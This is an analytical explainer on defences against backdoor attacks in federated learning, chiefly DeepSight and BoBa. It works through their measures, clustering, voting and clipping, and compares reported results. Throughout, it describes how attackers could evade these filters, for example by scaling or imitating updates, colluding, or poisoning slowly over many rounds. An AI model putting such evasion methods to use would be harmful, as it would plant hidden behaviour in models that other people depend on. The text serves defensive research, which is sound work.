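The count can also misrepresent how many labels a client has when there are few classes. Suppose an honest client has 30 examples spread evenly over two of ten classes, and the untrained model gives every class a probability of 10%. The predicted probabilities add up to 3 for each class. The two classes present have 15 examples each, which is 12 above the prediction, and the other eight have none, which is 3 below. Since 3 is only 25% of 12, only the neurons for the two present classes exceed the threshold, and the count is 2. If the same 30 examples cover three classes, each of those classes has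 10 examples, and the differences are 7 and 3. Since 3 is 43% of 7, all ten neurons exceed the threshold, and the count is 10. This example assumes identical features and a single gradient step, but it shows that two honest clients with similarly concentrated labels can fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

The measure fails when there are only two classes. The two softmax probabilities add up to one, so ordinary training changes the two output neurons by equal amounts in opposite directions. Both NEUPs are therefore always 0.5, every client has a count of 2, and DeepSight marks no client as suspicious.

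### Why scaling doesn't help the attacker

Scaling an update leaves its NEUPs unchanged. If the attacker multiplies the update by any number $\lambda \neq 0$, every energy grows by a factor of $|\lambda|$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{(|\lambda| E_s)^2}{\sum_r (|\lambda| E_r)^2} = \frac{\lambda^2 E_s^2}{\lambda^2 \sum_r E_r^2} = \text{NEUP}_s$$

The Threshold Exceedings depend only on the NEUPs, so scaling the update doesn't change them either. An attacker can't alter the count by multiplying a poisoned update by 100 to overwhelm the average, or by shrinking it to look harmless.

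The proof also holds for $\lambda = -1$, so reversing every sign in an honest update leaves its NEUPs unchanged. DeepSight therefore has to rely on its other measures to distinguish the two updates.

An attacker who edits the parameters directly is not limited to a single factor, and could imitate varied labels by adding small changes with alternating signs to the weights of a neglected neuron. These changes raise the neuron's energy while largely cancelling out in its score. Rieger and colleagues tested the cruder method of adding random noise to the poisoned models, and the backdoor failed in their intrusion-detection system at every noise level.

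### Comparing predictions on random inputs

The second way DeepSight looks for traces of a client's labels is to run the client's model. Training on many examples of one class tends to raise the probability of that class for other inputs too, as Shi and colleagues exploited with public pictures. DeepSight's server has no pictures or text to use, so it generates 20,000 random inputs $x_m$ and feeds them to both the client's model $w^k$ and the global model $w$. For each class it computes the Division Difference, or DDif:

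$$\text{DDif}_s = \frac{1}{20{,}000} \sum_{m=1}^{20{,}000} \frac{p_s(x_m; w^k)}{p_s(x_m; w)}$$

If the global model gives a class a probability of 0.10 on some random input and the client's model gives it 0.30, the ratio is 3. If another class falls from 0.10 to 0.08, its ratio is 0.8. All clients start from the same global model, so two clients with similar training data should change these probabilities in similar ways, even though the probabilities themselves mean little because the inputs are noise.

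Rieger and colleagues expect real backdoors to change predictions even when the trigger is absent, which a perfect backdoor would not do. They argue that when a large share of the examples has the target label, the probability of that label rises in general, even on random inputs. DeepSight still uses DDifs only to decide which clients resemble one another, and sets no limit above which a DDif is suspicious.

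A drawback of averaging ratios is that a single input can have a large effect on the result. If the global model gives a class a probability of 0.00001 on one input and the client's model gives it 0.1, the ratio is 10,000, and this input adds 0.5 to the average. The server repeats the calculation with three different sets of random inputs, which should make the result less dependent on any one input.

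Scaling an update changes its DDifs, because a model with a larger update makes different predictions. Rieger and colleagues write at one point that scaling does not affect DDifs, but their proof covers only NEUPs and the measures derived from them. Computing DDifs is also the slowest part of DeepSight. It took 5.7 of the roughly 6 minutes that the whole procedure needed for 100 word-prediction models with 20 million parameters each. The time grows in proportion to the number of clients, but the server can process different models in parallel.

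### Grouping similar clients

Distance-based filters reject clients that are unlike the others. DeepSight instead groups similar clients and then decides whether each group looks malicious. DeepSight can keep a group with unusual data if its members' labels are varied enough.

DeepSight measures the similarity between two clients using their NEUPs, their DDifs and the cosine distance between the changes in their output-layer biases. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the changes, so it is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Scaling an update up or down doesn't change the angle, but reversing its sign does, so cosine distance can separate an honest update from its reversed copy.

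For the grouping itself, DeepSight uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points without needing to know in advance how many there are. It first adjusts the distances so that isolated points don't act as bridges between clusters. The documentation of hdbscan, the software library that Rieger and colleagues used, gives the adjusted distance between points $a$ and $b$ as

$$d'(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

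where $\text{core}_k(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour. Points in dense regions keep their original distances, while an isolated point moves further from everything. The algorithm then lowers a distance limit step by step, cutting the links that are longer than the limit, so the points break up into smaller and smaller groups. If only a few points split off, they count as dropouts and the group continues without them. At the end, the algorithm keeps the groups that persisted the longest and treats the points outside them as noise.

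DeepSight runs HDBSCAN separately on the cosine distances, the NEUPs and each of the three sets of DDifs. It converts each result into a table of pairwise distances, with 0 for two clients in the same cluster and 1 otherwise. It averages the three DDif tables into one, averages that with the cosine and NEUP tables, and runs HDBSCAN again on the result.

For example, suppose two clients share a cluster according to the cosines, the NEUPs and one of the three DDif runs. Their DDif distance is 2/3, and their combined distance is (0 + 0 + 2/3)/3, or 0.22. If a malicious client copies an honest client's DDifs perfectly but the other two measures still separate them, their combined distance is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. An attacker therefore has to match honest clients on more than one measure to end up close to them.

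Rieger and colleagues chose HDBSCAN partly because attackers can fool k-means, a common alternative that divides points into a fixed number of clusters. In their test, 5 of 25 malicious clients sent random updates. With two clusters, k-means put the random updates in one and everything else in the other, and so accepted the remaining 20 poisoned updates. HDBSCAN formed more clusters. It tends to split a group unnecessarily rather than mix clients with different data. This helps keep poisoned and honest updates apart, but it also makes a specialist less likely to share a group with clients whose data are more varied.

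### The vote, and when the honest specialist survives

The server keeps a cluster only if fewer than a third of its members are flagged as suspicious. Otherwise it removes the whole cluster, including members that were not flagged. Rieger and colleagues set the limit well below half because they think DeepSight is more likely to miss a poisoned update than to flag a benign one.

A specialist labelled "suspicious" can therefore still be accepted if it is outnumbered. The outcomes below are for the honest client with two classes in the ten-class example, where the boundary is 4. "Varied" clients have counts above the boundary.

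| The specialist's cluster | Suspicious share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only the specialist | 1 of 1 | removed |
| Four other honest two-class specialists | 5 of 5 | removed |
| Two varied clients | 1 of 3 | removed |
| Three varied clients | 1 of 4 | kept |
| Five varied clients and one malicious client | 2 of 7 | kept, with the malicious client |

The vote can protect a specialist only if the clustering puts it with clients that have more varied data, which good clustering should avoid. Five hospitals that see the same two rare diseases would form a clear cluster, but all five would have low counts, so the vote would not help them. The vote seems better suited to borderline cases, such as a client with a count of 4 in a group whose other members have counts of 5 and 6.

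A client outside every cluster is in an even weaker position. According to the hdbscan *API Reference*, a cluster must have at least five points by default, and every leftover point gets the label −1. Rieger and colleagues do not explain what DeepSight does with these points. Their pseudocode starts with an empty list of accepted models and adds the members of each acceptable cluster. If the leftover clients belong to no cluster, the server never accepts them, however varied their labels are. If the program treats −1 as another cluster, the server accepts or rejects all the leftover clients together, so the outcome for the specialist depends on clients that may have nothing in common with it.

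The specialist is less likely to be labeled suspicious when many other clients are like it. If most clients hold two classes and have counts of 2, the median is 2 and the boundary is 1, so a count of 2 is above the boundary. But the honest clients' counts are then close to the attackers'. A backdoor client with a count of 1 is exactly on the boundary, and the description of DeepSight is inconsistent about whether that makes it suspicious. In the main text, a client is suspicious only if its count is below the boundary, while in the pseudocode it is also suspicious if its count equals the boundary. The outcome of the attack could depend on which version a programmer followed.

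If most honest clients hold a single class, the method cannot label any client suspicious. A client's largest NEUP always exceeds its own threshold, so every count is at least 1, while a median of 1 puts the boundary at 0.5. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), a later defence with the same first author, acknowledges that DeepSight's assumption does not hold in this case. In one such experiment in the DeepSight paper, the filter missed every malicious client, but the remaining steps still prevented the backdoor.

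So a two-class client may count as suspicious in one federation and normal in another, with the same data. Rieger and colleagues argue that the classifier is unlikely to label honest clients as poisoned, but that depends on the mix of clients. In one test in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), DeepSight flagged 29% of the honest clients.

### Clipping and averaging

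After the vote, the server limits the length of each remaining update, a step known as clipping. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes, and the limit $S$ is the median length of all updates in the round, including those from rejected clients. The server multiplies each update by

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{S}{\lVert \delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

If five updates have lengths of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 12, the limit is their median, 1.5. The update of length 12 is scaled down to an eighth of its length and the one of length 2 to three quarters, while the other three stay as they are. Updates tend to get shorter as training progresses, and the median shrinks with them, whereas a fixed limit would soon be too loose.

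Clipping also affects honest clients, since up to half of the updates in any round are longer than the median. If a specialist passes the vote but its rare classes require large changes to the model, clipping can reduce its contribution.

An attacker who can guess the median update length can scale a weak poisoned update up to that length without it being clipped. Clipping also does little to limit the combined influence of many malicious clients. If 25 of 100 clients are malicious and all of them pass the filter, they still have a quarter of the weight in the average. DeepSight relies on honest updates to outweigh a backdoor that is weak enough to pass the filter.

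The server then averages the clipped updates with equal weights and adds the average to the global model, as in ordinary federated learning. A rejected specialist still receives the new global model and can submit another update in the next round, but DeepSight will probably reject that update too if the specialist's data and the other clients' data stay much the same. If the specialist is rejected every round, the global model learns nothing from it.

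### What the specialist gets in the last round

In the last round, the server includes the rejected clients again. It clips all updates, but averages each cluster separately and sends each client the model of its own cluster. This mainly protects against attacks. If a poisoned cluster has passed the filter, its final model goes only to the clients in that cluster, and the honest clients have a last chance to remove the backdoor from their own model through training.

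The last round is also the only one in which a rejected specialist's data affect its model. Client 9 in the earlier ten-client example held only rare classes, and its update was (0, 1, 0), where the middle number is progress on those classes. If DeepSight had rejected it in every round and it formed its own cluster in the last one, its final model would be the global model plus (0, 1, 0). That is about what it would get by downloading the global model and training it once on its own data. Five specialists with the same rare classes would do somewhat better because they would share the average of their five updates.

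This does not help clients outside the Australian cluster, which still receive a model that has never learned to recognise kangaroos. If a malicious client is in the specialist's cluster, the specialist receives an average that includes the poisoned update, which DeepSight had kept out of the global model in earlier rounds.

The arrangement also requires a last round in which every client takes part. This is realistic for a few hospitals that train one model together for a fixed time. A phone keyboard model that is trained indefinitely, with 100 users per round, has no last round, and even if it had one, most users would not be in any of that round's clusters.

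## DeepSight in its authors' tests and in later ones

Rieger and colleagues reported that DeepSight stopped backdoors almost completely in word prediction, intrusion detection and image classification. When other groups tested it later, attack success rates were often above 40%. Most of the later tests used image classifiers, with fewer clients per round and attacks that lasted longer.

### Word prediction and intrusion detection

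The word-prediction test copied the setup of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Each client was a Reddit user with 150 to 500 posts, and a small neural network learned to predict the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000. After 5,000 rounds of training with 100 clients per round, 10 malicious clients tried to make the model complete "pasta from astoria tastes" with "delicious".

In the intrusion-detection test, the model learned what a home device's normal network traffic looks like so it could flag anything else. The attackers wanted it to accept traffic from Mirai, malware that infects such devices. Accuracy here is the share of normal traffic that the model accepts, and attack success rate is the share of malware traffic that it accepts. The main example was a smart weather station, whose traffic was divided among 100 simulated clients, 25 of them malicious. Half of the malicious clients' training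 data was poisoned.

In both tests, the attackers scaled up their updates and trained them to stay close to the global model. The table gives the results in percent.

| Defence | Words: attack success | Words: accuracy | Words: precision | Intrusion: attack success | Intrusion: accuracy | Intrusion: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22.4 | – | 100 | 100 | – |
| Krum | 100 | 22.6 | 9.1 | 100 | 84.0 | 24.2 |
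| Fixed clipping plus noise | 21.9 | 20.6 | – | 14.8 | 82.3 | – |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 22.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 32.7 |
| FLGuard | 0 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 0 | 100 | 59.5 |
| DeepSight | 0 | 22.6 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The word accuracies look low because guessing someone's next word is hard, and 22.6% is also what the model reached without an attack.

FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. This works for Reddit users, who write about different things, but not for weather stations, whose updates are alike even when they are honest. FLGuard rejects outliers, clips the remaining updates and adds noise. It stopped both attacks but also rejected many honest clients. In the word-prediction test, it removed all 10 malicious clients with a precision of 20.4%, which means it also rejected about 39 of the 90 honest ones, while DeepSight rejected no honest clients.

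Rieger and colleagues repeated the tests with five different trigger sentences and twelve types of Mirai traffic, and DeepSight kept attack success at zero every time. Across 24 types of home device, DeepSight reduced average attack success from 85.8% to zero and average accuracy from 97.2% to 96.5%. Accuracy fell much more on a few devices, including a smart light bulb (from 100% to 83.7%) and a smart speaker (from 100% to 87.5%). The filter rejected no honest clients in either case, so clipping is a more likely cause.

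The device results also give two reasons for caution. On a sensor gateway, the filter caught no malicious clients. Most of the poisoned updates there had Threshold Exceedings just above the boundary of 29 (honest updates averaged 57), and the later steps had to stop the attack. On three other devices, the attack failed even without a defence, so those results provide no evidence for DeepSight. One of these devices is the weather station, but in the same paper's main comparison the undefended attack had a 100% success rate on it. Rieger and colleagues do not explain the difference.

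### Images

For CIFAR-10, the attackers tried to make the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. For MNIST, they tried to make it classify any digit with a white rectangle on its left side as a 0. In both tests, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious.

On MNIST, the filter removed all 20 malicious clients and no honest ones, and attack success fell from 96.3% to 0.3%. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy was 92.2%, the same as without an attack, but the filter seems to have contributed nothing to this. Of the clients it accepted, 80% were honest, the same share as in the whole group, and the paper gives no precision. Both facts are consistent with the filter rejecting nobody and the later steps stopping the attack.

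### What filtering and clipping each stop

The same pattern appeared when Rieger and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data in the intrusion-detection test from 5% to 100%. At 5%, the filter caught no poisoned updates. At 8% and 10%, it missed 6 of 25. It rejected no honest clients at any level, and attack success stayed at zero throughout, which Rieger and colleagues credit to clipping. (A separate table in the paper has DeepSight catching every poisoned update at 10%, also on the weather station, so the exact number of misses is uncertain.)

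They also tested the two layers separately, varying the number of backdoors the attackers planted at once. Each backdoor corresponded to a different phase of the Mirai malware's activity. The table gives attack success rates in percent after 10 rounds, averaged over nine device types, with 65% of the malicious clients' data poisoned.

| Backdoors planted at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
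| No defence | 100 | 80.3 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Clipping only | 87.5 | 56.2 | 31.2 | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| Filtering only | 0 | 7.4 | 41.5 | 30.4 | 42.9 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Filtering completely stops an attack that plants a single backdoor, while clipping does little against it. With 13 backdoors, filtering lowers the attack success rate by only one percentage point and clipping lowers it by 32. Even without a defence, planting 13 backdoors instead of one cuts the attackers' success rate by more than half.

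Clipping and filtering work better together than their separate results would suggest. With three backdoors, attack success is 31.2% under clipping alone and 41.5% under filtering alone, but 0.6% under both. This may be because the filter still removes some of the poisoned updates and clipping shortens the few that remain, so updates from honest clients can outweigh them.

The filter's parts also compensate for one another. With 10% poisoned data on a smart plug, the classifier alone caught 36.7% of the poisoned updates, while the full filter caught all of them. In the word-prediction test, rejecting outliers by DDifs alone would have caught no poisoned updates, because the poisoned models were so similar to one another, and the honest ones so varied, that the clustering treated the attackers as the majority.

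### Attacks designed to evade DeepSight

Rieger and colleagues designed attacks specifically against DeepSight, and none succeeded. Attackers who left the output layer unchanged, to avoid detection through NEUPs, could not train the backdoor into even their own models. Attackers who imitated honest clients' DDifs evaded that measure but not the others. When attackers tried to merge the honest and poisoned clusters, 19 of 80 poisoned updates got through, but the backdoor still failed.

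DeepSight also stopped two attacks published by other researchers. One divides the trigger among several malicious clients, and its success rate fell from 64.5% to zero. The other uses unusual inputs that the model already handles poorly, and its success rate fell from 53.1% to 7.1%, below the 11.2% that ordinary mistakes produced without an attack.

### Tests by other groups

The most detailed later test is in *BackdoorIndicator*, where Li and Dai propose a competing defence. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round, and used strongly skewed labels ($\alpha = 0.2$). One malicious client took part in every round for 250 rounds. They combined four kinds of backdoor with four training methods and three starting times, for a total of 48 settings.

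DeepSight rejected between 0.2% and 10.4% of the poisoned updates and between 2.5% and 11.7% of the honest ones. In 35 of the 48 settings, it rejected a larger share of the honest updates than of the poisoned ones. Attack success ranged from 12.5% to 78.7%. It was usually lower than without a defence, but one exception was a trigger made of faint random noise, for which it was 78.7% with DeepSight and 73.3% without.

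Li and Dai also varied the data and the number of attackers. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for a backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern of pixels. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters.

| Setting | Poisoned updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong skew ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 6.0 | 6.1 | 78.3 | 44.7 |
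| CIFAR-10, milder skew ($\alpha = 0.9$) | 22.8 | 10.8 | 84.2 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 84.5 | 61.3 |
| EMNIST | 19.0 | 12.8 | 91.8 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% malicious | 5.6 | 17.2 | 89.2 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% malicious | 10.0 | 44.4 | 91.3 | 95.3 |

Only the last row is outside DeepSight's design, which assumes an honest majority. The filter found more attackers under milder skew than under strong skew, but attack success was also higher. Li and Dai's own method caught far more of the poisoned updates, up to 99.2%, but in the 48 settings it also rejected between 15.0% and 41.4% of the honest ones. DeepSight's false positive rate is therefore low partly because it rejected so few clients of any kind.

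In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) found similar attack success rates. With evenly split CIFAR-10 data, six attacks succeeded 45% to 52% of the time under DeepSight and 90% to 95% of the time without a defence. With skewed data, one attack succeeded 39% to 48% of the time. The rates were 61% on CIFAR-100 and 65% on Tiny-ImageNet. DeepSight also lowered accuracy by about three points when nobody attacked.

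These numbers may not describe the original DeepSight. Obioma and colleagues write that it applies spectral clustering to the covariance of the models' internal representations, whereas the 2022 design runs HDBSCAN on NEUPs, DDifs and bias changes. In *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found an error in another implementation of DeepSight. The published code for the 3DFed attack calculated DeepSight's cluster distances incorrectly, which made poisoned updates much harder to detect. Authors who propose a new defence also have little reason to tune an old one carefully.

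Benchmarks have less of this problem, and their results for DeepSight are mixed. Dao and colleagues used FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client is a real writer, so clients differ naturally. In each round, the server picked 30 of 3,550 writers. A tenth of all clients were malicious, and they poisoned 20 of the 64 images in every training batch. DeepSight caught 93.7% of the poisoned updates in three attacks, but only 56.7% and 31.4% in two others. Its precision ranged from 7.8%, meaning about 12 of every 13 clients it rejected were honest, to 59.8%.

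*BackDFL* reports less favourable results for DeepSight. The paper's attackers made up 15% of the clients and poisoned 25% of their data, above the 20% that Rieger and colleagues consider necessary for a strong backdoor. With a central server, three defences kept attack success at about 16% to 21%, but it reached 84% in a weaker group made up of DeepSight and two methods that rely on clipping. The ranking of defences depends heavily on how the attacker trains. FLAME, which clusters updates, clips them and adds noise, was one of the three successful defences in *BackDFL*. In Li and Dai's 48 settings, it caught almost no poisoned updates, because their attacker trained slowly enough to stay close to the honest clients.

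Researchers have also reported that several newer attacks, designed to imitate honest updates, get past DeepSight.

### Why the results differ

DeepSight assumes that honest clients have more varied labels than attackers, which is a safer assumption for word prediction than for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and when they are split very unevenly among clients, many honest clients have most of their images in two or three classes. If an attacker adds some poisoned images to similar data, the attacker's labels may look no less varied than those of honest clients.

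Two studies of other defences found the same difficulty. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) points out that a participant whose data come mostly from one class shifts the model's predictions towards that class, which can look like a backdoor. *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection* (Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues) examines changes in the output-layer biases, which DeepSight also uses. The largest and smallest changes clearly separated malicious from honest clients when CIFAR-10 was evenly split, but the two groups were much harder to tell apart with digits written by 3,383 people.

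However, few classes and strong skew don't fully explain the results. DeepSight's filter worked perfectly on MNIST, which also has ten classes, but caught only 6.4% of the poisoned updates on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

The number of attackers in a round probably matters too, because DeepSight's vote keeps or removes whole clusters. With hdbscan's default minimum cluster size, a single poisoned update makes up at most a fifth of its cluster, which is below the one-third limit for removal. Even if the server correctly flags that update, it keeps the cluster unless it also flags some honest updates, and then it removes the whole cluster. If Li and Dai used the default, this could explain why DeepSight rejected poisoned and honest updates at such similar rates. Rieger and colleagues had 10 to 25 malicious clients in most rounds, enough to form clusters of their own.

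A third difference is the malicious client's learning rate, which in Li and Dai's main tests was 0.025, half that of the honest clients. A low learning rate tends to produce a small update, which clipping leaves unchanged. In Rieger and colleagues' intrusion-detection tests, low learning rates alone did not defeat the filter, but the attackers in those tests poisoned half of their data and made up a quarter of the clients.

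The length of the attack may matter even more. Many of Rieger and colleagues' intrusion-detection tests lasted only 10 or 20 rounds, compared with 250 in Li and Dai's. Li and Dai argue that clipping, which limits the size of updates, only slows down an attacker who keeps taking part. An update that adds almost nothing to the backdoor in one round can still be dangerous if the attacker sends a similar one in each of the next 249. In the original tests, clipping protected the model whenever DeepSight's filter failed, so its performance over long attacks is important, but those tests provide little evidence about it.

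### Language models

None of these tests fine-tuned a large language model. The Reddit test came closest, because its attack began after the word predictor had trained for 5,000 rounds, but that model had only two layers of 200 neurons each. Dao and colleagues' benchmark also supports sentiment analysis with ALBERT, a small language model. DeepSight's filter needs more than two classes, so it cannot work on that task if the only labels are positive and negative.

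Text generation has a large vocabulary, which should suit DeepSight better. But an attacker may want the model to produce whole sentences instead of a single word, which would spread the poisoned labels over many words. Fine-tuning also often trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the output layer unchanged. Every update energy is then zero, and the NEUPs are zero divided by zero. DeepSight would have to use traces of the labels in other layers, or rely on the DDifs, which need only the model's predictions.

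## BoBa: grouping clients by inferred labels before judging them

DeepSight clusters clients by several indirect traces of their data, then decides which clusters are malicious. BoBa, which Wang, Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to defend against backdoor attacks, first estimates each client's labels. It then groups clients that share labels and looks for outliers only within each group. For example, the server compares a hospital that sees rare diseases with other hospitals that see them too, so its unusual data should no longer make it an outlier.

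In every round, the server goes through four steps:

1. It estimates from each update which classes the client has plenty of.
2. It forms one cluster per class from clients with plenty of that class. A client can belong to several clusters.
3. Within each cluster, it casts votes on behalf of every member for the other members whose updates are most similar.
4. It turns each client's votes into a weight for the average.

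The name BoBa stands for "booster", because its first two steps can be added to older outlier detectors built for clients that all have similar data. *BOBA* (Bao, Wu and He, 2024) is a different method, also designed for label skew.

### A yes/no table of classes

Wang and colleagues call the first step DDIG, for data distribution inference from gradients. It uses the class score $I_s$ from the earlier worked example, computed from the output-layer gradients. The server compares each client's scores with a threshold $\beta$ and fills in a table:

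$$A_{s,k} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } I_{s,k} > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The client with seven examples of class A, two of B and one of C had scores of 7.33, −2.67 and −4.67. With $\beta = 0$, its entries are yes for A and no for B and C.

Whether a client has any samples of a class is easier to infer than how many it has. When clients took several local steps on MNIST, *GDBR* recovered only 62% to 67% of the individual labels but at least 90.5% of the classes. BoBa's task is a little harder than detecting whether a class is present, because it has to infer whether a client has enough samples of that class.

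The scores measure a client's balance between classes more than its amount of data. For each example, the terms $y_s - p_s$ add up to zero over all classes, so under plain gradient descent a client's class scores also add up to zero. A client with 400 examples of each of three classes would get a score of about zero for all three from an untrained model. If $\beta$ is slightly positive, the server classifies this client as having too few examples of every class. Wang and colleagues tune $\beta$ in experiments where they know the true labels, but a real server would have to choose it without those labels.

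The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but the clients in the experiments use Adam for five local epochs. This mismatch probably harms a yes/no table less than it would exact counts, because Adam distorts the size of each parameter's movement more than its direction.

Wang and colleagues compared the inferred table with the true one, counting 200 examples of a class as enough. To vary the skew, they spread a share $1-p$ of the data evenly over 50 clients, sorted the rest by label, cut it into 1,000 blocks and gave each client 20. All entries were correct on all three datasets at every level of skew except $p = 0.2$, where accuracy was 89%, 94% and 96%. They attribute the errors to the nearly even data, which make sufficient classes hard to tell from insufficient ones, and expect little harm because outlier detection works well on such data.

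For comparison, a server that always answered "no" at $p = 0.2$ would be right at least 80% of the time on MNIST and at least 90% on CIFAR-10. Each MNIST client had 1,200 examples. About 96 in each class came from the evenly spread part, and the other 240 could raise at most two of the ten classes to 200. The same calculation gives the CIFAR-10 figure, with 1,000 examples per client. The perfect scores at higher skew are better evidence, but every client had the same amount of data, so the test could not show whether DDIG distinguishes a large number of examples in a class from a large share. A later version of the paper shows the estimate for only one client and gives no error rate.

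The attack experiments add little evidence about DDIG. Wang and colleagues write that these experiments are based on a perfect table, since accuracy was 100% at the default skew of $p = 0.4$. It is unclear whether the server estimated the table in those runs or was given the correct one.

### Limiting the clusters

BoBa limits the size of each cluster and the number of clusters each client can join. Without these limits, each client would join the cluster of every class it has enough data from. Common classes would then have large clusters, and clients with varied data would be in many clusters, both of which would distort the vote.

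The membership limit is the average number of sufficient classes per client. The size limit is the number of clients times the membership limit, divided by the number of classes and rounded down. For example, with four clients, three classes and a membership limit of 2, the size limit is 8 divided by 3, which rounds down to 2. The server starts with each client in every cluster it qualifies for, then removes clients from clusters one at a time until both limits are met.

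| Class | Clients with enough data | Cluster after removals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

- Class 1 has three clients, one too many. The server removes the one with the most memberships, which is client 3 with three.
- Class 2 also has three. Clients 2, 3 and 4 now have two memberships each, so there is a tie. A program that takes the first of the tied clients removes client 2.
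- Class 3 has two clients, and no client is in more than two clusters, so the server stops.

The result meets both limits, but clients 1 and 2 are each in one cluster, while clients 3 and 4 are each in two. If the server had broken the tie by removing client 3, clients 2 and 4 would have been the ones in two clusters.

Wang and colleagues accept that this greedy procedure may not find the best arrangement, and justify it by calling the problem NP-hard, meaning that no fast exact method is known. That claim seems to be mistaken, because keeping as many memberships as possible under per-class and per-client limits is a maximum-flow problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly.

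In BoBa's illustration with 12 clients and ten classes, each client belonged to five of the ten clusters. Eight clusters had six members, one had five and one had seven.

### From votes to weights

Each member of a cluster votes for its nearest neighbours. It has half as many votes as the size limit, rounded down, so a limit of six gives each member three votes. By default, "nearest" means the smallest angle between two updates. The server can also run a few clean examples of its own through each client's model and compare the outputs of the second-to-last layer. This may expose an attacker whose update points in an ordinary direction.

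The server adds up the votes $V_k$ that client $k$ receives in all its clusters and converts them into trust scores with a softmax:

$$T_k = \frac{e^{V_k}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

It then adds a tenth of the previous round's score, a hundredth of the one before, and so on, and rescales the results $\bar{T}_k$ to add up to one. Finally, it shortens or lengthens every update to the same length and computes the new global model, with $\lambda$ as a learning rate:

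$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \lambda \sum_k \bar{T}_k\, \frac{\delta_k}{\lVert \delta_k \rVert}$$

An attacker therefore gains no weight in the average by scaling its update. The server also discards an update if the client's trust score in the previous round was below the median.

The softmax is sensitive because each extra vote multiplies a client's trust relative to the others by $e$, or about 2.7. If four clients receive 18, 16, 15 and 11 votes, their scores are 84%, 11%, 4% and 0.1%. An attacker with few votes has almost no influence, but one or two honest clients can determine most of a round's result, much as in Krum. The median rule is also harsh because, in any round without ties, half of the clients are below the median even if nobody is attacking.

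### How the limits hinder colluding clients

Malicious clients can send identical updates so that they are always one another's nearest neighbours. If trust depended on average similarity, their perfect match would raise their scores. A vote counts the same however close the match is, so if a cluster contains two colluders, each can give the other only one vote.

In a cluster of six clients with three votes each, suppose two collude and the four honest ones resemble one another. Each honest client gets three votes from the other honest clients, and each colluder gets one from its partner. The colluders must cast their remaining four votes for honest clients, so an honest client averages 4 votes and a colluder gets 1. Over five such clusters the gap is 15 votes, which makes an honest client's trust about 3 million times higher than a colluder's. With three colluders and three honest clients,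 both sides average the same number of votes, and with four colluders, the malicious side averages more.

The limits stop colluders from gaining votes in other ways. Without the membership limit, a client that seemed to have plenty of all ten classes could collect votes in ten clusters while others collected them in five. In the four-client example, client 3 could receive up to five votes without the limits and at most two with them. The size limit keeps a common class's cluster from outvoting a rare one's. If the number of votes per member grew with the cluster, each member of a cluster of 30 would have 15 votes, compared with three in a cluster of six.

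However, the limits cap memberships but do not make them equal. In the four-client example, every client has one vote per cluster and only one possible neighbour to give it to. Clients 1 and 2 therefore get one vote each and clients 3 and 4 get two each, whatever their updates look like. The softmax then gives clients 3 and 4 a combined 73% of the weight. If they are malicious, they control the round without needing to imitate other clients.

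### The lone specialist again

In the earlier ten-client example, only client 9 had rare classes. If we treat common and rare as two classes, every client has enough data from exactly one, so the membership limit is 1 and the size limit is 10/2 = 5. Client 9 is alone in its cluster and gets no votes. The other cluster has to shrink from nine clients to five, and the four it loses get no votes either. If the remaining five share their ten votes evenly, each has 17.6% of the trust, while client 9 has 2.4% instead of the 10% it would have under plain averaging. Client 9's trust is also below the median, so the server will discard its update if it takes part in the next round.

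This is partly intentional, because Wang and colleagues set the membership limit above the smallest number of classes any client has, "effectively screening out the impact of clients with significantly smaller class numbers". BoBa therefore protects a specialist only if enough other clients share its classes and it has about as many classes as the average client. If five hospitals see the same two rare diseases, DeepSight would probably reject them as a group. In BoBa they can at least vote for one another, but they will still get fewer votes if most hospitals see six diseases.

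An implementation that follows the paper's pseudocode may give a different result. The pseudocode sets the size limit to the number of clients in the smallest class, which here is 1. Half of 1, rounded down, is 0, so nobody votes and all ten clients, including the attacker, have equal trust. A single rare class could therefore prevent voting for every client.

### Results

The main experiments used 50 clients, 5 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 clients at random in each of 60 rounds. Each attacker trained on its clean data plus up to 500 examples with a trigger, so up to a third of its training data was poisoned. The 2024 version of the paper covers four attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a later version covers six attacks on four datasets.

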